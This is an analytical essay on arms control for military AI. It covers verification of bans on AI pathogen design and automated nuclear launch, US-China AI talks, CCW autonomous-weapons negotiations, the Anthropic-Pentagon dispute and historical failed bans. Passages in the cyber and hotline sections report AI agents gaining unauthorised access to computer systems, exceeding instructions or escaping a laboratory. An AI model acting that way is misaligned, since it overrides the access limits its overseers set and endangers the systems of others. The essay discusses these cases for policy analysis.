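Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to 24 military technologies. They rate each one for distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones) and integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use it). Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is poor, and a close look reveals more when integration is high.

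| Distinguishability | Integration | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Few obstacles to a deal |
| Low | Low | Nuclear technology | Intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities |
| High | High | Aircraft and naval vessels | Monitoring from outside, or inspection within strict limits |
| Low | High | Drones and cyber weapons | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

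AI help with pathogen design falls in or very near the dead zone. A weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory could run the same model on the same computers, and most rich countries have biotechnology companies. Vaynman and Volpe treat biological agents as niche weapons because only a few specialised military units handle them. Inspectors looking for such weapons would therefore learn little about the rest of an army, but they might learn a lot about the drug industry.

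It is harder to say whether rivals could check a ban on automated nuclear launch. No civilian business fires nuclear missiles, so a launch system can't be mistaken for a civilian one. But two military uses are hard to tell apart, because software that advises an officer may look exactly like software that replaces him. Nuclear forces are also fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, which is why states could accept inspectors at nuclear power plants. Inspecting the launch network would be harder to accept, because the network is itself a military secret, while power plants are well away from such secrets.

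Both placements apply the theory beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not communications or other supporting technology. Vaynman and Volpe also hold politics constant, although a change of government can make an agreement possible or destroy it even if the technology stays the same.

### When weak checking is good enough

A weapon often hurts the enemy about as much as it helps the army that uses it. A state that gives up little by complying with a ban therefore usually loses little if another state cheats, so it can tolerate poor verification. For example, nobody inspects for blinding lasers, and a country that discovered a rival's secret stock of them would have a grievance but would hardly be in danger.

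This link between gain and harm does not hold for disease. An engineered pathogen might be nearly useless as a weapon and still kill enormous numbers of people if it escaped. The anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk came from a weapon that the Soviet army never used. Coe and Vaynman's inequality includes only the cheater's gain, so a low G shows that a state has little reason to cheat, but not that other states could withstand the harm if it did. Their deterrent also depends on ending the deal once someone detects cheating, but with a contagious agent, the first sign of cheating may be an epidemic.

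Poor verification is no reason to refuse a ban on AI-designed pathogens, because without the ban a rival could do the same work with less fear of exposure. But a government that signed and then relied on the ban, cutting its disease surveillance and vaccine stocks, could end up worse off than if it had never signed.

Automated launch also risks harm far greater than the gain, but a state that automates the decision shares the danger, because a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation within the hour. Checking would mainly reassure a rival who might otherwise automate out of suspicion, and it might not have to be very reliable to do that.

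### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of about four people, while the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention employs several hundred. Members of the biological treaty can submit annual reports on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and defence research, but little more than half have done so in recent years. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

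Members have tried to add stronger checks. In 1993 a group of government experts reported on 21 possible measures, including inspections and remote surveillance, and concluded that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain sites, receive visits to them and accept investigations when another member had serious suspicions.

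In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Vaynman and Volpe expect inspections in the dead zone to have both of these problems. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks have not resumed.

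The security worry had a real basis. Weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs, to study the threat. Officials regarded the projects as lawful defence, but an inspector who found either one might have judged it a violation.

A smaller arrangement had already failed for similar reasons. After President Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme in 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Western teams saw several civilian laboratories in Russia, and Russian teams toured American facilities, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s without any Western inspector entering Russia's military biological laboratories.

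President Trump revived the subject at the UN in September 2025, when he promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the convention. Software could compare scientific papers, equipment purchases, satellite images and the members' own reports to find laboratories whose activities did not match their governments' declarations. States could do much of this without entering anyone's territory, so it would improve detection while exposing few secrets. But innocent discrepancies are much more common than secret weapons laboratories, so most of the sites it flagged would probably be harmless, and somebody would still have to visit them. The members would also have to agree on who built the system and chose its data. More than a year later, no such system seems to be in use.

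The convention's members have a working group on strengthening the treaty, whose seven subjects include compliance and verification. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group held its second-to-last session in August 2026 and had only five negotiating days left. Delegates made progress mainly on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology. They remained divided over controls on transferring biological materials and equipment, because some wanted easier access for peaceful work and others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers. The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block an inspection system that all the others want.

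Rivals can test some AI models for themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test how much it helps with dangerous biology, and anyone who can get an account can do the same with a commercial service. If a ban is meant mainly to keep this help from private users, the models that matter most are also the easiest to test. Coe and Vaynman would call such a ban a closed deal, meaning one that a state can monitor without the other side's cooperation.

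Such tests show only what a model will do today, not what it could do after further training, and a subscriber sees only what the service's filters let through. Governments would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous result without publishing questions that could guide an attacker. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a military laboratory keeps to itself.

### What a launch system could show

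Satellite images can show missile silos, submarines in port and bunkers under construction, but not what a computer inside a bunker does. An officer and a program can send the same electrical signal, so the signal alone may not show which of them sent it. Technicians can also replace a program quickly, so even a full inspection of the code might soon be out of date. No nuclear state is likely to allow such an inspection anyway, because an enemy could learn from the code how to block or forge a launch order.

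A state could instead show how it has arranged the people and equipment around the software. It might keep its AI systems on computers with no connection to the launch equipment. Where data has to cross between the two, it could install a one-way link, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Launch crews could then send out status reports, but nothing could come back along the same line. The state could demonstrate that two people must act together to launch, as in American missile bunkers. Or its officers could describe their doctrine to a rival's officers, including who may give an order and what crews do if they lose contact with the capital.

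| Demonstration | What it would prove | What it would leave open | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | No visible connection at the inspected site on that day | Connections elsewhere; AI running on the launch network itself | The layout of the command system, and so where to attack it |
| One-way data links | Data cannot return along that line | Other lines | The equipment used and where it sits |
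| Two-person procedures | The crew on show cannot launch without two people | Whether other posts work the same way; whether crews merely obey a screen | Timing and routine, much of it already public in the American case |
| Exchanges of doctrine | What the state is willing to say | Whether it is true | Only what the state chooses |

The most conclusive measures also reveal the most to an enemy. The most useful thing to inspect would be the point where a launch order enters the launch network, because that is where a person has to be, but it is also the point an enemy would most like to find. No demonstration can rule out a second route for orders, such as Perimeter, which was built alongside the ordinary chain of command.

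The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets at inspected sites through managed access, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. This is sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but under a launch ban they would need to examine the computers.

Two-person procedures and talks about doctrine are therefore the most likely place to start, though they prove rather little. A good precedent dates from the end of 1999, when Russian and American officers feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and produce false warnings of attack. About twenty Russians spent several weeks at an air force base in Colorado, watching information from American warning systems alongside American officers. The Americans shared results without showing how the systems worked. The two countries then agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow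 but never opened it.

Rivals have also made promises about nuclear forces with no verification. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, and the United States and China made a similar agreement in 1998. Neither side could check compliance, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. An unverified promise not to automate launch would be worth a little more, because building such a system takes years and many engineers. Outsiders learned about Biopreparat and Perimeter largely from people who had worked on them, and a written ban would at least give an uneasy engineer a clear violation to report.

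### The hotline

If a state offered such demonstrations voluntarily, they would be confidence-building measures rather than arms control. An arms control agreement restricts what its parties may have or do, and often includes ways to check and enforce compliance. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other or helps them talk in a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the American–Chinese talks on AI as a confidence-building measure.

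Its examples come mostly from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. Such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped giving other European states the information about its forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document. But a government that suddenly stops sharing such information gives its neighbours some warning.

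China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

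In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using the channel could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command and control. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, expected the November round to cover how to define a major risk, deadlines for reporting and the consequences of failing to report.

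The American goals overlapped with these. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could matter more for a pathogen ban than the hotline, because each government must trust the other's tests before relying on the results.

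Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November but published no rules for the channel. Trump told reporters the next day that they would agree on "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Udinmwen observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. The next formal round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it produced.

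Few people expect the talks to lead to arms control soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an AI treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The dialogue also depends on the trade talks it is part of, and the US-China trade truce comes up for renewal in January. Even a lasting channel would do little to verify a ban. A government could use it to explain an accident, such as an agent escaping from a laboratory or a false alarm in a warning system, but a state that had secretly automated its missiles would not use it to disclose that.

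## Where a line between low-value and high-value uses could hold

Rivals can see very little of each other's launch computers and laboratories, so a narrow ban has to rest largely on states' own willingness to keep it. That willingness depends a good deal on where negotiators draw the line. Four tests help to separate the lines that might hold from those that probably won't:

- **The state gives up little.** This is U in the earlier inequality, the gain from keeping the banned use.
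- **Valued uses stay free.** This is C, the collateral cost.
- **People can recognise the line in a crisis.** An officer with minutes to act should know whether an order would cross it, and ideally the other side should be able to tell as well.
- **The value of the banned use is unlikely to rise.** A state that signs because it loses nothing may leave once it would lose something.

The last two have some support from past cases. CNAS warns that an ambiguous agreement can lead to widespread use of the weapon. Crootof's point that an earlier rule helps a later ban does not apply to weapons that new technology has since made more useful.

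The table applies the tests to six possible bans. Its entries are judgements, and some would differ from one state to another.

| Use to ban | Does the state give up little? | Do valued uses stay free? | Can people recognise the line in a crisis? | Will its value stay low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine launch of nuclear weapons | Yes with submarines at sea; less clearly without | Yes | By the state itself, yes; by rivals, hardly | Probably, while submarines stay hidden |
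| AI pathogen design | Mostly, for nuclear powers | Not yet | No | Doubtful |
| AI-run attacks on nuclear command systems | Probably | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | No | Partly | No | No |
| Offensive cyber operations | No | No | No | No |
| AI advice to commanders | No | No | No | No |

A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons is the line most likely to hold. The rule can be stated in one sentence, a president knows whether he gave the order, and the armed forces keep their warning and planning software. Chang (2025) reaches a similar view in *Taming the Terminator*, a survey of military AI. He thinks rivalry between the great powers is too strong for comprehensive international rules, and would start by prohibiting a few high-risk uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons.

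Pathogen design does worse on these tests than its reputation suggests. Nuclear powers would give up little by banning it, but developers cannot yet remove the dangerous capability without some risk to medicine, and investigators cannot tell from an outbreak whether anyone used software to design the pathogen. A ban could still be worth having, because the tests measure what a use is worth to states, and this ban would mainly be meant to keep the capability from everyone else.

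Two of the uses, advising military commanders and cyber operations, fail every test. The US military has confirmed using AI tools in the war with Iran and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited the same war when he wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. No government that believes AI is key on the battlefield will give up its advice to commanders. Cyber operations are similar, and they pose the added difficulty that a company testing its own defences needs much the same skills as an attacker.

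### Attacks on nuclear command systems

A narrower ban within the cyber category looks more promising. It would prohibit AI from deciding on its own to attack the networks a rival uses to control its nuclear weapons. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each published proposals of this kind in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals.

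Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell an accidental attack from an ordered one. This worry has some recent basis, since Anthropic reported in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

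Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

The two proposals overlap, but Sisson's rule governs only the start of an attack. Once a person has approved the attack, an AI system could presumably choose its own route through the network and do more damage than anyone intended. Jiang's rule might forbid that, depending on what "autonomously" means.

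His most useful suggestion may therefore be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warns, both governments could use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. One might accept an officer approving a list of targets in the morning, while the other might expect a person to approve each intrusion.

Chang describes an American scheme with three levels of human involvement that could serve as a starting point. With a human in the loop, a person authorises each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes once the machine is on. The two governments could agree that only having a human in the loop counts as control for nuclear networks, and leave the rest of cyber warfare out of the agreement.

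A state would give up fairly little under either proposal, since both allow a person to order the same attack. It would lose speed, which could become more valuable. Jiang describes a defensive AI system that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A military that depended on automatic defence would be reluctant to exclude the networks it most wanted to protect.

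The targeted state would also find the line hard to recognise. Its technicians might discover an intruder in a command network without knowing whether a person sent it or whether its purpose was spying or sabotage. A rule against entering such networks for any purpose would be much clearer, but nuclear states would give up more by accepting it, because they badly want to know what their rivals' forces are doing. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents to reduce some of the confusion. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that existing crisis lines work well even for simpler events, since Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" of February 2023.

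Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have spent far longer on autonomous conventional weapons, which many armies want. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under the CCW, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its instructions were to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the experts could discuss what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding.

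They adopted a report on 4 September 2026. Their chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for delegates the following week, and his remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts had agreed on:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
- a statement that the existing laws of war apply;
- a requirement for human judgement and control, with some detail about how people exercise it;
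- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand its likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description is a real achievement. Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen, writing for the Hoover Institution, lists the lack of an accepted definition first among the legal obstacles to controlling AI weapons. But much of the rest of the text restates duties that armies already have. Austria's delegate complained that a few governments had forced fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

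Russia accepted the report but rejected new restrictions. Its delegate saw "big advantages" in these weapons and no convincing argument for a preventive ban. He supported human control but said states should decide what form it takes, which is the arrangement Jiang worries about.

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel was enough to block the approach.

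The compromise came early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair, because the experts can now write an agreement instead of only listing its possible contents, but the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding one finished by the end of 2026.

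The governments that refused were being asked to give up only some of these weapons. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, Cordula Droege of the ICRC says that it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict others so that they behave predictably. Even these partial limits would cover weapons that major military powers want to keep. The large UN vote for negotiations in the autumn therefore matters less than it seems to, because the opponents include some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

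### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same line also caused a dispute inside the United States, between the government and a supplier. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a strategy for achieving "military AI dominance". Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy requires every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use".

Anthropic's Claude models were already used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but the company's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to drop the two exclusions. He wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk" and use emergency production powers against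 it.

The department carried out the first two threats. In March it formally designated Anthropic a risk, cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes, and the results so far conflict:

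- In August a federal court in California found one designation invalid and an unconstitutional act of retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the majority thought it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority did not require any hostile intent by the company, and the dissenting judge would have.

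Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to hear the case again, and it was still pending in mid-November.

The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On a simple version of the low-utility argument, it should have accepted the exclusions, because they would not have blocked any use it intended at the time. Instead, it chose to lose a supplier whose models it was using widely.

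One explanation is that the Pentagon, planning for the 2030s, wanted to keep fully autonomous weapons available, which Amodei conceded "may prove critical" to national defence. The other is that it objected to a company setting the limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government on this ground, arguing that a supplier of vital software creates uncertainty for commanders if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former national security officials reply, in a filing quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can keep a promise to build AI safely if the Pentagon can impose such a penalty for any safeguard it dislikes.

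Both explanations are probably right, but only the wish to keep the option is much evidence about whether a government would agree to a treaty. A government that refuses limits set by a contractor might still accept them in an agreement that binds a rival to the same limits.

Anthropic's two exclusions are also not equally likely to hold. Its case against surveillance rests mainly on democratic values, which better software would not change. Its case against autonomous weapons rests largely on their unreliability, which the company offered to help the Pentagon reduce through research. If that research succeeded, much of the reason for the exclusion would disappear. A line that depends on current technical flaws does poorly on the fourth test.

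### How older lines failed

The classic example of rising value is the ban on bombing from balloons. At the Hague in 1899, states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to limit the promise to five years. He argued that balloonists could not then aim, so their bombs would mostly kill the wrong people without deciding the outcome. He did not want to forbid in advance a later machine that might strike accurately at a critical moment and shorten a war.

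The declaration lapsed before states renewed it in 1907, four years after the first aeroplane flight. Britain and the United States signed the renewal, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. In 1911 an Italian airman dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. Negotiators had also forbidden the bombardment of "undefended" towns by any means, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that they did not foresee how little protection air defences would give against bombers.

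The low-utility argument explains equally well why this ban was adopted and why it failed. Delegates gave up bombing from the air because it was useless at the time, and Crozier's time limit shows they knew that could change. Better drafting would not have saved the ban, because its wording already covered aeroplanes.

The submarine rules failed for a slightly different reason. States had learned during the First World War how valuable submarines were against merchant shipping, and in a 1936 protocol they tried to make that use humane. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. More than forty states joined, including Germany.

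A submarine's main protection is staying hidden. To obey the protocol, it had to surface and give warning, which left it exposed to even a lightly armed merchant ship, and it had no room for the crew the protocol required it to save. On the day Britain entered the war in 1939, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently by mistake. Germany then loosened its rules step by step. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg the judges found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the protocol but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and Americans had fought in similar ways.

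The rule forbade only one way of using submarines, but it was the way that worked. If a ban on autonomous weapons required a person to approve every shot, it could have the same fault wherever an enemy jams the radio link between the weapon and its operator.

Tear gas and other riot-control agents show how an exception can weaken a stricter rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use them but forbids armies to use them "as a method of warfare", a phrase it never defines. The line was hard to draw partly because of how the United States had used tear gas in Vietnam. In 1965 American officials defended it as a humane way to deal with fighters mixed in with civilians. Troops later used it to drive people out of bunkers into the open, where artillery and bombs could kill them. Tear gas does little harm by itself, but it had become highly valuable to the military when combined with other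 weapons.

Because of the exception, governments can lawfully make, stock and train with the agents, so soldiers can usually get them. In November 2024, the convention's oversight body confirmed that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukraine accuses Russia of using such agents thousands of times. Still, armies in that war have not moved from tear gas to nerve gas, so the larger ban has survived violations of the rule on tear gas.

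### Total bans and exceptions

Lamberth and Scharre attribute the better record of total bans to their simplicity. Each side can tell what the other has promised, and a weapon that is always wrong to use attracts more stigma than one that is only sometimes wrong to use. Under the submarine and bombing rules, crews had to judge during battle whether a target was permitted.

Some exceptions cause little trouble, however. Many police forces use expanding bullets, which are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander, although the 1899 rule forbids them in war. The arrangement has lasted fairly well, probably because soldiers have less to gain from such bullets than from tear gas. An exception seems dangerous mainly when it keeps a tool available to people with a strong reason to misuse it.

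Complicated rules have also worked in some treaties. The American and Soviet governments agreed on long, detailed limits for missiles. Lamberth and Scharre say these succeeded because only two parties had to agree and because the limits applied to what each side built in peacetime, not to what it did in war.

A ban on machine launch would share some of those advantages. It would need few parties, and a state would mostly keep or break it in peacetime, when engineers set up the launch system years before a crisis. The medical exceptions in a pathogen ban, by contrast, would cover the scientists best able to misuse them.

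Negotiators can also choose whether to define the line by technical feature or by purpose. A technical limit is easy to apply but becomes outdated, as the 400-gram limit on explosive bullets did. Defining the line by purpose, as the blinding-laser protocol does, keeps it relevant for longer but makes compliance harder to check. Purposes can also be open to dispute, as the phrase "method of warfare" shows.

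A line can be based on how systems are connected, such as a rule that keeps AI models disconnected from the nuclear launch system. Such a rule does not go out of date when the components improve, and applying it does not require knowing what a designer intended. It is clearly the best choice for nuclear launch, but a state can leave the forbidden connection unmade while changing everything around it.

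### How a launch ban could wear away

If all nine nuclear states promised that no machine would ever give a launch order, they could keep that promise and still improve their warning and planning software. Lora Saalman of SIPRI noted in February 2026 that China and the United States had agreed on human control of nuclear decisions even as both showed signs of integrating AI further into their nuclear systems.

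Let f be the chance of a convincing false alarm in a given year, m the chance that the staff or software then wrongly recommend a launch, and h the chance that the leader refuses. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is

f × m × (1 − h)

The figures below are invented, with f at 1 in 100, as in the earlier example of false alarms.

| Stage | Time for the leader | m | h | Chance of a mistaken launch in a year |
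|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff officers study the warning and brief the leader | 6 minutes | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Software combines the sensor data and ranks the responses | 4 minutes | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Software recommends one response and prepares the order | 1 minute | 0.02 | 0.05 | about 1 in 5,300 |
| The machine gives the order | None | 0.02 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 |

Only the arrangement in the last row breaks the promise. In the third row, a person still decides, as the promise requires, and the software makes a fifth as many errors as the staff officers did. Yet the danger has almost quadrupled because the leader has nearly stopped refusing. Full automation would add very little further danger.

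Faster software could give a leader more time to decide whether to launch missiles, but the government may use the minutes saved to launch sooner, or a rival's faster weapons may take them away. The leader also has less and less reason to object to the software's advice, because it has been right in every exercise, the officers who once offered a second opinion have other jobs, and everything on the screen has passed through the same program.

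The balloon ban ended because the forbidden weapon became too useful to give up. This ban fails differently, because the permitted software does so much that the forbidden step would save only a minute. The ban becomes easier to keep as it achieves less, and a government could point to a perfect record of compliance the whole time.

A better rule would define what counts as a real human decision. It could require a minimum time between the warning and a valid order, a source of information that the software has not processed, and protection for officers who refuse. Each state could also include unannounced false alarms in its exercises and estimate h by counting how often its officers reject a bad recommendation. If h stayed at 0.80 with the best software in the table, the chance of a mistaken launch would be 1 in 25,000, lower than in any of the four rows.

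A country with submarines at sea would lose little by accepting these conditions. But if the minimum time were long enough to be useful, a country that keeps its missiles in silos would give up the chance to fire them before incoming warheads land, which is probably why it bought the faster software.
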